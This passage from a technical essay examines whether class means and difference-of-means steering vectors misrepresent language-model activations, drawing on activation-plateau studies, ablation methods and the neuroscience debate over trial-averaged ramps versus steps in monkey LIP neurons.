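*Curveball Steering* makes the same case for behaviours such as power-seeking, which have no obvious order. It tries to measure how curved the activations are by taking pairs of points and dividing the length of the shortest path that stays near the data by the straight-line distance. A ratio of 1 is supposed to mean flat space. Across 500 random pairs for each of four behaviours, many ratios were well above 1, and they were higher for some behaviours than for others.

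These ratios don't establish curvature, because the two distances are in different units. To find the paths, the team trained autoencoders, networks that compress each activation into a short code and then reconstruct it. They measured the length of the curved path by how far the reconstructed activation moves, but they measured the straight-line distance between the codes. If the reconstruction just multiplied every code by 5, every ratio would be 5 even though the space was flat. If it stretched some directions more than others, the ratios would also vary without any curvature. Comparing the path with the straight line between the two reconstructed activations would fix this.

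The steering results don't depend on that measurement. The method maps activations into new coordinates using polynomials of their entries, takes the difference between the class means there, moves each activation along that difference, and maps the result back. It also adds back whatever part of the original activation the mapping lost. The method still uses an average, but the same step in the new coordinates can shift each input's activation differently.

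On two-choice questions about four behaviours, this method beat the ordinary difference of means in seven of eight comparisons across two small models. In Llama 3.2 1B, it raised the probability of the power-seeking answer by 47 percentage points, against 16 for the difference of means. The largest gap was for corrigibility in Phi-3.5 mini, at 93.4 points against 2.1. The difference of means moved none of the four behaviours by more than 3 points in that model, so the baseline may not have been working properly.

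The results were different for open-ended answers, where the curved method won three of eight comparisons on humour, rudeness, excitement and sadness, tied one and lost four. In the Llama model, it raised a judge's rudeness score by 26 points on a 100-point scale, while the straight method raised it by 86.

The team attributes the gains partly to clustered steering directions. They split the non-corrigible activations into groups with K-means, computed a steering vector for each group, and found that these vectors lay far from the overall one and formed clusters of their own. K-means always returns groups, as the previous section explained. The detailed analysis comes from corrigibility in the Llama model, the one behaviour comparison where the curved method scored lower, with 17 points against 21, so clustered directions are evidently not enough to give it the higher score.

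The size of the shift may matter more. For the three behaviours where the curved method did better in the Llama model, it tended to take longer steps for activations farther from their matched partner, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.54. For corrigibility, the fourth behaviour, the correlation was −0.42, and for the four open-ended traits it was close to zero. A straight vector whose length depended on the input might capture some of the same gain.

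### What "off-distribution" means in 4,096 dimensions

A mean can lie far from every activation even when the activations don't follow a curve. In the normal distribution from the previous section, nearly all points lie about 64 from the mean. The distribution has 4,096 dimensions, the width of Llama 3.1 8B, with a variance of 1 in each. A point's squared distance from the mean is therefore a sum of 4,096 squares that each average 1, which comes to about 4,096, and the square root of 4,096 is 64.

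The points are even farther from one another than from the mean. They are typically √8192 ≈ 91 apart, because the difference between two independent points has a variance of 2 in each dimension. The mean has an atypical length, but it is also where the probability density is highest. It would count as off-distribution in a test based on length, but as more central than any real activation in a test based on distance to real activations.

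The same is true of midpoints. The midpoint of two typical points has a length of about 45 instead of 64. The reduction is smaller for real activations, because they share the large offset described in the first section. If two activations have equal length and a cosine similarity of c, their midpoint has √((1 + c)/2) times that length. This is 71% at c = 0, but 94% at c = 0.75, the similarity that Zeng and colleagues found between random text activations in UniAR. A weekday midpoint can therefore have an almost normal length and still lie deep inside the weekday circle.

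The strictest test is whether any prompt produces the state. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved that steered activations almost always fail this test. For any two given prompts, the squared distance between the first prompt's steered activation and the second prompt's natural activation is a smooth function of the model's weights, of a kind that is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with probability zero. They proved that it is not zero everywhere, so an exact match has probability zero. There are only countably many pairs of prompts, so the probability that any pair matches is also zero. The theorem covers steering vectors made from differences of means, and it assumes smooth activation functions and ordinary random initialisation.

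This is a useful warning for safety testing, because a steering vector that makes a model misbehave may have put it in a state that no prompt can produce. But the theorem is too strong to be a good criticism of averages. The states that prompts can reach are isolated points, so even moving an activation by a billionth of a unit would almost surely miss them. The theorem shows that a steered state doesn't exactly match any state a prompt can produce, but it doesn't show that the steered state is far from those states or that the model handles it badly.

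Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) offer a more practical test in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*. They trained a diffusion model, the kind of network that generates images by removing noise, on a billion activations from ordinary web text. After steering Llama 8B, they added noise to the steered activations and used the diffusion model to remove it, which should move the activations closer to natural ones. For the same strength of effect, the denoised activations produced more fluent text than the original steered ones. This held for features from a sparse autoencoder and for three personality traits, among other tests.

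Strong steering seems to push activations into regions where the model works less well, and some of the damage can be repaired. The steering vectors often had to be at least as long as the activation itself, so we can't conclude much about small shifts from this. The repair also doesn't show that the natural region is curved, because it might work mainly by restoring a normal length and spread.

### Plateaus around real activations

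Another way to test whether a state is unusual is to put it into the model and see how the later layers respond. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, rotated activations from an early layer of GPT-2 in random directions, keeping their length fixed. When they started from a real activation, the output barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. The output began to change at once when they started from artificial activations drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the real ones.

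Real activations are thus surrounded by a plateau that a random point in the same cloud lacks. This shows more than the distances in the last example did, because the artificial points had typical lengths and spread. A mean and a covariance matrix leave out something that affects the model's output. Heimersheim cautions that the explanation may be trivial, such as GPT-2 behaving oddly on unnatural activations.

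In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) followed straight lines between pairs of real activations in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. One pair came from the prompts "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". The output stayed nearly constant at first, jumped sharply around the middle and then stayed nearly constant again. For similar prompts in the smallest model, the output changed steadily instead. The jumps were sharper in larger models and grew sharper during training, and untrained models showed none. They found similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

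An average of two dissimilar activations may therefore not act like a blend. Unless the average falls right at the boundary, the model's output will resemble its output for one of the two. The jumps between weekdays look similar, but they came from a late layer, with little of the network left to produce a plateau.

One proposed explanation is that each activation combines a few active features from a much larger set, which Heimersheim and Mendel suggest might be roughly 100 out of 20,000. If so, real activations use only a small part of the space, and an average over many texts is an unusual mixture. A feature that is fully active in 1% of the texts appears in the average at 1% strength, along with thousands of others. But under the same theory, networks suppress small amounts of many features, because they would otherwise interfere with one another. Most of these weak features might then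 have little effect on the later layers, which would respond mainly to what the texts share. That would help explain why averages work as well as they do.

However, an activation built from the right features doesn't necessarily have a plateau. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial activations from sparse autoencoder features in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*. Even those that resembled real activations in another test had no comparable plateau. None of these experiments started from a class mean. Doing so would be easy and would show whether the model treats the mean like a real activation.

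Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested difference-of-means vectors for concepts such as gender, wealth and verb tense in six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They measured how far they had to rotate an activation toward each vector, and toward mixtures of two vectors, before the output changed substantially. If only the overall size of the change mattered, the two contributions in a mixture would combine as a sum of squares, with a power of 2. The best-fitting power was about 2.3, which means that an activation has to be rotated farther toward a mixture than toward a single vector. Random directions and principal components gave a power of about 2.

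This favours the difference of means as a direction, because the models respond to it more readily than to a blend of two such directions. But the effect is small, since a power of 2.3 means that an even mixture needs a push only about 5% larger when a model is equally sensitive to both vectors. In an earlier version of the idea, Heimersheim and Mendel found that GPT-2 was more sensitive to directions toward other real activations than to random ones, but Heimersheim later wrote that the choice of baseline might explain much of this difference.

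### The mean as a neutral replacement

Researchers also use averages in ablation, a way to measure how much a component contributes to a task. They replace the component's output with a value that carries no information about the current input and see how much worse the model does. The replacement may be zero, the component's mean output (mean ablation), or its output on another input (resampling).

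Replacing a component's activation with its mean might disrupt the rest of the network if the component never enters that state, which would exaggerate the component's importance. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) separates two kinds of harm from such replacements. Deletion is the loss of information that the component would have supplied. Spoofing is the harm from the replacement value itself. That value may make the network treat the input as a different one, or it may conflict with information from other components and put later layers in a state that never occurred in training.

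One way to reduce spoofing is to search for the constant replacement value that does the least damage. No other replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average. A random replacement picks among constants, so its expected damage is an average of theirs and can't be lower than that of the best one.

The test used GPT-2 and unfinished sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store, and Mary gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, replacing its output with the least damaging constant caused only 33% as much damage as using the mean, 18% as much as resampling and 11% as much as using zero. About two-thirds of the damage from mean ablation therefore came from the replacement value rather than the missing information, so the objection is right that the mean is not neutral.

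But resampling did worse, even though it always inserts a value the component really produces. The distances from the normal distribution help to explain this. For any distribution, the average squared distance from one random activation to another is twice the average squared distance to the mean. If damage grew in proportion to squared distance, resampling would do twice as much damage as inserting the mean. The ratio of the two medians is about 1.9. The match may be partly luck, but it shows how an unnatural value in the middle can do less damage than a natural one from the wrong input.

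Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, found that most individual neurons had outputs spread symmetrically around zero. A few had two peaks, and their mean could fall in the gap between the peaks, so the team tried replacing each neuron's output with its most common value. Mistral 7B predicted 60.1% of next tokens correctly with nothing replaced. With half its attention neurons replaced, it predicted 51.3% correctly using the most common value, 49.7% using the mean and 48.0% using zero. Resampling activations from other inputs left only 18% to 27%, though this comparison was harsh because those inputs were random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text. In an image model, the mean, zero and the most common value worked about equally well. Using a value that a neuron often takes instead of its mean therefore helped only slightly,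 probably because few neurons had a mean far from their peak.

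## The dispute over averaged recordings in neuroscience

Neuroscientists were arguing about averages before anyone averaged a language model's activations, and they had a stronger reason to average. A neuron signals with spikes, brief electrical pulses that it sends to other neurons, and it sends few around any one event. A neuron that fires 30 times a second sends an average of only 1.5 spikes in 50 milliseconds. The number also varies when the same event is repeated. On the usual assumption that spikes occur at random around some underlying rate (a Poisson process), a researcher needs about 100 spikes to estimate the rate to within 10%, which takes about 67 repetitions with this neuron.

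### Tuning curves and trial averages

A tuning curve shows how many spikes a neuron fires, on average, for each value of a stimulus. To find out which pitch a neuron responds to most, a researcher plays tones of 10, 100 and 1,000 hertz many times each, counts the spikes and plots the average count for each tone. A trial average shows how the response changes over time. The researcher lines up recordings of many repetitions, or trials, at an event, such as the appearance of a stimulus, and averages the firing at each moment before and after it.

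In *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024) call trial averages "the main staple of systems neuroscience". Much of what neuroscientists know about how single neurons respond to faces, hold memories or plan movements comes from these averages.

Tuning curves can also produce shapes like those in the previous section. Neurons in the primary visual cortex have bell-shaped tuning curves for the orientation of a line, which peak at different angles for different neurons. *The dynamics and geometry of choice in premotor cortex* (2023) plots the population's average response to each angle as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, and the points form a ring. As with the weekdays, separate averages for each angle trace the ring, but a single average over all the angles would fall in the middle.

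### A ramp that no trial contains

Suppose a neuron fires at 10 spikes per second and, once in every trial, jumps to 50. The jump is equally likely to come at any moment within one second. After t seconds, the neuron has jumped in a share t of the trials, so the average rate is

10·(1 − t) + 50·t = 10 + 40t

The average across trials is a smooth, straight ramp. It passes through 30 spikes per second at the half-second mark, although the neuron never fires at that rate. At that moment, the rate is 10 in half the trials and 50 in the other half, so the mean falls between them, as in the earlier two-cluster example.

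The slope of the ramp is also misleading, because it depends on how much the timing of the jumps varies between trials, not on how quickly the neuron changes. If all the jumps came within half a second, the slope would double, but each jump would be just as sudden.

Jumps are hard to detect from the variance across trials because researchers record spikes, not the underlying rate. At the half-second mark, the jumps give the rate a variance of 20² = 400, whereas identical ramps would give it none. But in a window of 25 milliseconds, the neuron sends 0.75 spikes on average, and random firing alone gives this count a variance of 0.75. The jumps add only 400 × 0.025² = 0.25. Measuring this difference reliably takes many trials, and ramps that vary from trial to trial would add some variance too.

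### Monkeys judging moving dots

The best-known dispute over such ramps concerns the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a part of the monkey brain involved in planning eye movements. In the standard experiment, a monkey watches a cloud of flickering dots, some of which move together to the left or right, and reports the direction by looking at one of two targets. Each LIP neuron responds most when the monkey plans to look at a particular region, called the neuron's response field. If one of the targets lies there, the neuron's trial average ramps up before the monkey chooses that target. Stronger motion makes the ramp steeper.

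The usual explanation is that these neurons add up noisy evidence. In the drift-diffusion model, the total x changes in each short interval Δt by

Δx = μ·Δt + noise

The drift, μ, depends on the direction and strength of the motion, and the variance of the noise is proportional to Δt. The monkey decides when x reaches a bound. On a single trial, x wanders up and down. Averaging over trials cancels the noise and leaves the drift, which appears as a ramp. But sudden jumps at varying times would also average to a ramp, as the example above shows.

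In *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making* (2015), Latimer, Yates and colleagues compared the two explanations by fitting a model of each to the individual-trial spikes of 40 LIP neurons whose average firing rates ramped. In the ramping model, the firing rate follows drift-diffusion until it reaches an upper bound. In the stepping model, the rate starts at an undecided level and jumps once, at a random time, to a high or a low level. They scored each model by how probable it made the observed spikes, with a penalty for complexity.

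The stepping model described 31 of the 40 neurons better than the ramping model did. The evidence was strong for stepping in 25 neurons and for ramping in 6. The direction of the inferred step also predicted the monkey's choice better than the neuron's spike count did, although the model was not given the choices.

Latimer and colleagues also aligned the trials to the inferred step times instead of the start of the motion, and the ramp became a sharp step with flat firing on both sides. This is weak evidence for stepping, because aligning noisy data to the points where it seems to change most will make almost any change look sudden. The team acknowledges that this result doesn't rule out ramping.

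### Objections to the steps

In a *Comment* on the stepping result, Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016) objected that steps could not explain other experiments on LIP. In some of these, the monkey could answer as soon as it was ready. If the neurons stepped at the end of the decision, the step should appear when researchers align the trials to the eye movement. But in slow trials the average climbs gradually, without first staying at a neutral level. This argument itself relies on trial averages, and it fails if the neurons step at scattered times before the decision is complete.

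Their other experiment addresses that possibility by replacing the dots with a sequence of shapes, each of which favoured one of the targets by a certain amount. The neurons' firing went up or down by a graded amount after each shape. A neuron that can step only once should respond less to later shapes, because it is more likely to have stepped already, but the responses did not shrink.

Shadlen and colleagues also thought the model comparison was unfair. The monkey in the 2015 data watched the dots for 500 to 1,000 milliseconds, but its accuracy did not improve with longer viewing. They estimated that it used perhaps 70 to 310 milliseconds of the motion, and that this period could begin at any time in the trial. A short ramp that starts at an unpredictable time looks a lot like a step. The stepping model allowed a jump at any time, but the ramping model fixed the time when the ramp began.

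Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2016) replied in their *Response to Comment* that most of this was irrelevant to their claim, which was only that steps describe the spikes of most of these neurons better than drift-diffusion does.

That claim depends on how well the ramping model represents drift-diffusion. Zylberberg and Shadlen (2016), in *Cause for pause before leaping to conclusions about stepping*, criticised the model for having an upper bound but no lower one. When the evidence favours the other target, a real neuron's firing rate falls and then levels off, at about 10 spikes per second on average in these data. The model's rate keeps falling toward zero, so every late spike counts heavily against the model.

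To show how much this matters, they simulated neurons that followed the ramping model exactly. The comparison correctly favoured ramping for all but one of the simulated data sets. When they added a constant 10 spikes per second to the same rates, it strongly favoured stepping, even though the changes in firing still came from drift-diffusion. The real neurons showed a similar pattern. Ramping fitted better for 5 of the 9 neurons whose low level was under 2 spikes per second, but for only 4 of the other 31.

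Zylberberg and Shadlen demonstrated the bias by altering data, but they did not correct the model. Zoltowski and colleagues (2019) corrected it in *Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics Underlie Spiking Responses of LIP Neurons* by letting the ramping model level off above zero and flatten out at high rates. The corrected ramping model accounted for roughly as many neurons as the stepping model did. But for many neurons, the fitted ramps contained so much noise that they were hard to tell from jumps.

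In *Brittleness in model selection analysis of single neuron firing rates*, Chandrasekaran, Soldado-Magraner and colleagues (2018) argue more generally that researchers always compare one mathematical version of each theory rather than the theories themselves, so changing a detail that has nothing to do with the theory can change which theory the comparison favors. The missing lower bound is one such detail.

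### Recording many neurons in the same trial

A few dozen spikes from one neuron were evidently not enough to settle the question. Recording many similar neurons at once would help, but this was difficult in LIP. *Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates* (2025) explains that neurons there with the same response field are not grouped together, so older electrodes could not record many of them at once.

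Steinemann and colleagues recorded 54 to 203 LIP neurons at a time, using new probes with hundreds of contacts. Two monkeys completed 17,826 trials of the dots task over eight sessions. At each moment of a trial, the team computed a weighted sum of all the neurons' activity, which gave a single curve for that trial. Computing this sum is the same operation as projecting an activation onto a direction.

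They chose the weights in several ways. One set made the sum as close as possible to a straight ramp on every trial, and another came from principal component analysis. The simplest set gave equal weight to the neurons whose response field contained a particular target and no weight to the others. The different sets produced similar curves for a given trial.

These single-trial curves rose and fell irregularly and spread apart over time, unlike the smooth average. On trials with weak motion, their variance grew steadily at first, and the correlations between earlier and later moments closely matched those of a diffusion process.

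Steps can produce the same variance and correlations as diffusion, so these statistics are less conclusive than they seem. For example, a signal might start at 0 and jump once, by +J or −J with equal probability, at a time spread evenly over one second. By time t it has jumped in a fraction t of the trials, so its variance is J²·t. Its covariance between time t and an earlier time s is J²·s, because only the trials that jumped before s contribute. Pure diffusion with a variance of J² per second has the same variance and covariance. However, the jumping signal takes only three values, so a test for multiple peaks in the distribution could in principle tell the two processes apart.

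The single-trial curves are better evidence. If the whole population had jumped together, the jump should have been visible in single trials, but the published examples meander.

The link to behaviour is the most convincing evidence. Steinemann and colleagues analysed trials with weak motion in which the monkey took at least 670 milliseconds to respond. Even among trials with identical motion, the curve's height between 200 and 500 milliseconds predicted which target the monkey would choose and how soon. The predictions improved over time. Once the team accounted for the height at 550 milliseconds, the earlier heights added much less to the predictions, and the reduction was significant in 47 of 48 comparisons. This would be expected if the later height already reflects the evidence accumulated earlier.

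So the old averages showed the drift correctly, at least for the population as a whole. But they removed the diffusion, which explains why a monkey chooses left on one trial and right on the next when the dots are equally ambiguous.

The study doesn't establish what individual neurons do. Talluri and Nienborg (2024), in *Tracking the evolution of a single choice*, compare the neural population to a flock of birds that turns as a group while its members follow different paths. They doubt that such differences between neurons would matter for behaviour if the population follows drift-diffusion.

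Both sides could be right in at least two ways. Lee, Tsunada and colleagues (2022), in *Cortical circuit-based lossless neural integrator for perceptual decision-making*, simulated a circuit that stores the accumulated evidence as the location of a patch of active neurons. A second group of neurons reads this location, and its total activity ramps up, although some of its neurons step and others ramp. *The dynamics and geometry of choice in premotor cortex* proposes instead that all the neurons follow one shared decision variable, each with its own tuning curve. A neuron with a very steep curve would then seem to step even while the variable changed gradually.

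The single curve may also be partly a product of the task, in which the monkey uses one eye movement to report both that it has decided and what it has chosen. In *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations*, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2026) separated the two reports. Their monkeys first looked at a neutral target to show that they had decided, and later looked at one of two other targets to show their choice. Zylberberg and Shadlen found distinct but coordinated representations, so a single weighted sum may not be enough for more complicated tasks.

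### Mixed results from dopamine and scalp recordings

The same question applies to dopamine neurons. For *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity* (2021), Hamilos, Spedicato and colleagues trained mice to wait after a cue, usually for at least 3.3 seconds, and then lick for juice. They measured the neurons' activity in 12 mice with a fluorescent protein that brightens when the cells are active.

The team sorted the trials by when the mouse licked and averaged each group separately. Every group's average ramped up between the cue and the lick. The ramps were steep before early licks and shallow before late ones, but they ended at nearly the same level. A single average over all the trials would have blurred the relationship between the ramp's steepness and the time of the lick.

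Individual trials were less clear, with about half fitting a ramp better and about half a step, although Hamilos and colleagues favour ramps overall. These single-trial signals are not comparable to those from single LIP neurons, because the optical fibre collects light from many cells at once. Each trial's signal is therefore already an average over neurons, and a step in it would mean that many cells changed together.

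In a separate experiment, the team activated the dopamine neurons with light during the wait, which made the mice lick earlier without triggering an immediate lick. Suppressing the neurons made the mice lick later. This is good evidence that dopamine affects the timing, but dopamine could have the same effect if the natural signal rose in steps.

Researchers who record brain activity through the scalp have a similar problem, because the stages of a decision take different amounts of time on each trial. Weindel, Borst and van Maanen (2025), in *Decision-making components and times revealed by the single-trial electroencephalogram*, tried to correct for this before combining trials. Their 26 participants judged which of two striped patches had the higher contrast. The team modelled each trial as a sequence of brief voltage patterns that always occur in the same order but at varying times.

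The data supported five such events, including two for seeing the patches and one for preparing the hand movement. The last event coincided with a ramp over the parietal scalp, and the ramp's timing and steepness predicted whether the answer was correct. The method still combines information across trials, since it assumes that every trial contains the same five patterns. But it allows their timing to vary between trials, so it avoids the assumption of shared timing that turns steps into ramps.

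### What a neuron receives

Mark Humphries, in The Transmitter's *Averaging is a convenient fiction of neuroscience*, makes a more basic objection. A neuron can respond only to the spikes arriving from other neurons at that moment, not to an average over trials. Researchers who treat an average as the brain's signal therefore assume that the variation among neurons cancels out, so that the neurons' combined activity at each moment resembles the average over trials. Humphries points out that nobody had checked this assumption, although important theories, including the one about LIP, depend on it.

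The usual defence is that a neuron downstream receives input from many cells at once and can average over them. Zylberberg and Shadlen state the assumption openly: the average of one neuron over many trials stands in for the average of many neurons in one trial. A simple formula shows when this works. Let the firing of neuron i in trial k be

rate = m + sₖ + eᵢₖ

where m is the typical response, sₖ is a deviation that all the neurons share in that trial, and eᵢₖ is noise private to one neuron in one trial. Averaging over trials leaves m. Averaging over neurons in one trial leaves m + sₖ. The two agree only if there is no shared deviation, and in LIP the diffusion is a shared deviation.

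Averaging over neurons still reveals sₖ very effectively. Steinemann and colleagues recorded about 19 neurons per session that responded to a particular target, and the activity of pairs of these neurons had an average correlation of only 0.067 across trials with the same motion. If the neurons have equal variance and every pair has this correlation, the shared part makes up about 7% of a single neuron's variance. It makes up 58% of the variance in the average of 19 neurons, and would make up 88% in the average of 100. The shared signal can therefore make up most of what a downstream area receives, even though it is very hard to see in one neuron.

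The areas that trigger the eye movement may well receive something close to a plain average of the activity of LIP's target neurons. These neurons were only 9% to 21% of those recorded, but their unweighted mean predicted choices and response times about as well as weighted sums of the full population did. They also provide most of LIP's connections to those areas. The recordings don't show how the areas weight their inputs, so the plain average remains an inference.

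These results answer much of Humphries's objection for one brain area and one kind of task. But they support averaging over neurons, whereas the classic ramps came from averaging over trials.

### Neuron models and learning curves

Averages can also fail when there is no noise. Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues (2002), in *Failure of averaging in the construction of a conductance-based neuron model*, studied simulated neurons with five kinds of ion channel, the pores that carry electric current across a cell's membrane. They varied the strength of each kind at random and kept the neurons that fired one spike per burst. They then built a neuron with the group's average channel strengths. It fired three spikes per burst, so it did not belong to the group it was meant to represent.

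Averaging fails here because the channels compensate for one another. Suppose a neuron works properly whenever the strengths of two channels multiply to 4. Neurons with strengths (1, 4) and (4, 1) both work, but a neuron with their average strengths, (2.5, 2.5), does not, because the product is 6.25. The working neurons lie along a curve, and averaging them gives a point off that curve. The previous section described the same geometry for activations. Using an actual member of the group, such as the medoid, would avoid the problem.

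*Methods for building accurate models of individual neurons* (Saska and Nowotny, 2016) explains why the problem is hard to avoid in practice. To measure one kind of channel, researchers block another with drugs, and many of these drugs do not wash out completely, so researchers often measure different channels in different cells. A model that combines these measurements may not match any real cell, even if nobody calculates an average.

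In *The learning curve*, Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam (2004) found the ramp problem in animal behaviour. Psychologists had long plotted a group's average performance during training and seen it improve gradually. In data from pigeons, rabbits, rats and mice, individual animals mostly improved abruptly, each after a different amount of training.

The arithmetic is the same as for the jumping neuron. If 20 animals each switch from never responding to always responding, a different one in each of 20 sessions, the group's average response rate rises by 5 percentage points per session. A theorist might conclude that learning strengthens a little with each session, although no animal learned that way. The slope would again depend only on how much the animals differ in when they start to respond. Gallistel and colleagues recommended measuring that starting point separately for each animal.

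### What carries over to artificial networks

Researchers who study a language model can record every entry of every activation, whereas even the best recordings from LIP include only a small sample of its neurons. A model also computes the same activations each time it processes the same text, apart from tiny rounding differences, so the average of 1,000 runs would match the first run. The model's output may vary because each new token is chosen partly at random, but researchers can avoid this by fixing the text.

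Language models therefore have no real equivalent of the trial average. A class mean averages over different inputs, so it cancels differences in their content. In the formula x = αf + b + v from the first section, v is everything peculiar to one example. For a neuron, v includes noise that no experimenter can reproduce, but for a language model, all of v comes from the text. Some of it may still not matter to the model's later layers or to the researcher's question. Averaging is a reasonable way to cancel subject matter and wording, but researchers can't justify it on the grounds that single activations are too noisy to study.

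Mistaking steps for a ramp is just as easy, however. Suppose a researcher projects the activation at each token of many stories onto a direction for sadness, then averages by token position. If every story turns sad in a single sentence, but that sentence comes anywhere between the 50th and the 150th token, the average will rise smoothly over those 100 tokens. The researcher could wrongly conclude that the model builds up its representation of sadness gradually. To check, the researcher only has to plot the stories one at a time, whereas neuroscientists needed new probes to look at single trials.

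Humphries's argument applies to these networks with little change, because a later layer receives the activations for the current text and never the mean of a class. The usual defence also applies. Each unit in a layer computes a weighted sum of the entries of its input, much as a neuron downstream of LIP may combine many cells. The model therefore does average over the entries of one activation, with suitable weights, but it does not average the activations of 1,000 separate texts.

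Averages over tokens fall in between, because attention heads move information between tokens by averaging. For the token it is currently processing, a head gives each token up to that point a weight. The weights aₙ are never negative, and they add up to 1. The head then computes

output = V·(a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … )

where the x's are the tokens' activations, rescaled to a standard size, and V is a matrix that the model learned in training. The expression in brackets is a weighted average. If a head gave equal weight to all 200 tokens of a story, it would compute their plain mean before applying V.

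For this reason, the mean over a story's tokens is more likely than a class mean to describe something inside the model. But it rarely matches exactly what attention computes. The attention weights depend on the text and are often very uneven, and V usually discards most of the average's dimensions. The model also adds the result to the current token's activation instead of replacing that activation. The model can therefore use the information in an average over tokens without its own activation ever matching that average. This may be why, in the experiment on imagined scenes described earlier, the average over tokens captured each scene well but the model could not continue writing from it.

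## Does averaging explain why steering fails on some inputs?

A steering vector that works on average can still have the opposite effect on many inputs. In a standard set of tests, steering made the model less likely to show the intended behaviour on about a third of inputs. Critics of averaging argue that the right shift differs between inputs, so the mean shift suits few of them. Defenders suggest instead that the examples may be poor, the model may not represent the behaviour clearly, or researchers may have picked the wrong layer or strength. Others think the problem is adding a vector at all, in which case a better way of computing it would not help much.

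### Inputs that move the wrong way

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) showed how large the problem is. They built difference-of-means vectors for 40 datasets of two-choice questions in two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. Most of the datasets test for a trait or attitude, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later.

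A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, before it turns the scores into probabilities. The team measured the logit of the answer that matches the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer, at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. The slope of this difference against steering strength is positive when steering works on an input and negative when it backfires.

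In several datasets, almost half the inputs had a negative slope. The slopes clustered around one value in the easiest datasets, but in harder ones they often formed two clusters, one of which was sometimes negative.

When there are two clusters, the answer labels sometimes explain the split, so the clusters don't necessarily reflect two kinds of input that need different vectors. Each question's answers are labelled A and B, or Yes and No. Tan and colleagues balanced the examples so that each label matched the behaviour equally often, but the vectors still worked better for one label than for the other. The favoured label varied between datasets.

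Suppose a vector raises the matching answer by 1 relative to the other answer, but also raises A by 3 relative to B, whatever the answers mean. The matching answer then gains 4 when it is A and loses 2 when it is B. If the inputs are split evenly between these cases, the average effect is still +1, but the effects form two clusters and the vector moves half the inputs away from the matching answer.

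This bias accounted for much of the variation in some datasets and little of it in others. For the behaviours that could not be steered at all, Tan and colleagues suggested that the datasets were too small or poor, that the model had no linear representation of the behaviour, or that one label covered several separate behaviours. Averaging would be the cause only in the last case. Steering also tended to work well on the same datasets in both models (a rank correlation of 0.77), so the dataset seems to matter more than the model. The correlation doesn't show which explanation is right, since two models could share a messy representation as easily as they could be affected by the same bad questions.

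### Seven ways to build the vector

Braun and colleagues tested whether better prompts would help. They used 36 of these datasets and Llama 2 7B Chat, building each vector from 250 examples and testing it on 500 others. They counted an input as wrong-way if steering lowered its logit difference at all.

In the basic prompt type, described in the first section, the matching or non-matching answer follows the question. The other six types add an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, five worked examples, or both, with or without the appended answer.

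All seven prompt types moved the average in the right direction, and none was clearly best. Between 29% and 43% of inputs moved in the wrong direction, depending on the prompt type. This share varied much more between datasets, from 3% to 50%. A vector unrelated to the behaviour should move about 50% of inputs in the wrong direction, so the worst vectors failed to control the behaviour rather than reversing it.

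Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that vectors built from the same questions with different prompt types often pointed in quite different directions, with cosines from 0.07 to 0.86. The vectors still tended to succeed on the same datasets, with correlations above 0.8 for many pairs of prompt types. Their success on individual inputs was much less correlated, and for some pairs the correlation was negative.

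An input that one vector pushes the wrong way may respond well to another vector built from the same questions. This is some of the best evidence for the critics, because it suggests that adding a vector can work on such an input and that the first vector's direction was wrong for it. But answer labels could produce the same pattern, because a vector that favours A and one that favours B will tend to have opposite effects on individual inputs.

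The thesis goes too far in concluding that better training data can't solve the problem, because all seven prompt types reuse the same questions. If those questions are a poor test of the behaviour, rewording the text around them won't help. The team also tested every vector on one standard prompt format, which may have favoured vectors built from similar prompts.

### What directional agreement measures

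Braun and colleagues found two properties of the training activations that predict how well steering will work for a dataset. One is directional agreement, the mean cosine between the individual activation differences and their average. Directional agreement has a simple relation to the length of the average.

Divide each difference by its own length, so that u₁, u₂, …, uₙ all have length 1, and let m be their average. The cosine between uᵢ and m is uᵢ·m / |m|. Averaging this over all the examples replaces uᵢ with m, so

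directional agreement = m·m / |m| = |m|

The square of this length is the average of uᵢ·uⱼ over all pairs of examples, including each example paired with itself:

|m|² = 1/n + (1 − 1/n)·c

Here c is the average cosine between two different examples. With hundreds of examples, 1/n is tiny, so |m|² is almost exactly c. A directional agreement of 0.5 therefore means an average pairwise cosine of only 0.25. A typical difference is then 60 degrees from the average and about 76 degrees from another typical difference.

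The formula also gives a value above zero for unrelated directions. If 250 differences were all perpendicular to one another, their directional agreement would be about 0.06, because each one contributes to the average. With ten differences, it would be about 0.32.

Papers use both versions, which makes their values easy to misread. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (Robertson, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the average pairwise cosine, so a value of 0.25 there corresponds to about 0.5 on Braun's scale.

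Real differences vary in length, but a similar relation holds. The length of the steering vector divided by the average length of the differences equals their mean cosine with the steering vector, weighted by the length of each difference. Braun's thesis reports the inverse of this ratio. On average, the differences were about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable. The table shows what these ratios imply if all the differences in a dataset have the same length.

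| Length of differences relative to the steering vector | Cosine of one difference with the average | Cosine between two differences | Cosine of a 100-pair average with the true average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.99 |
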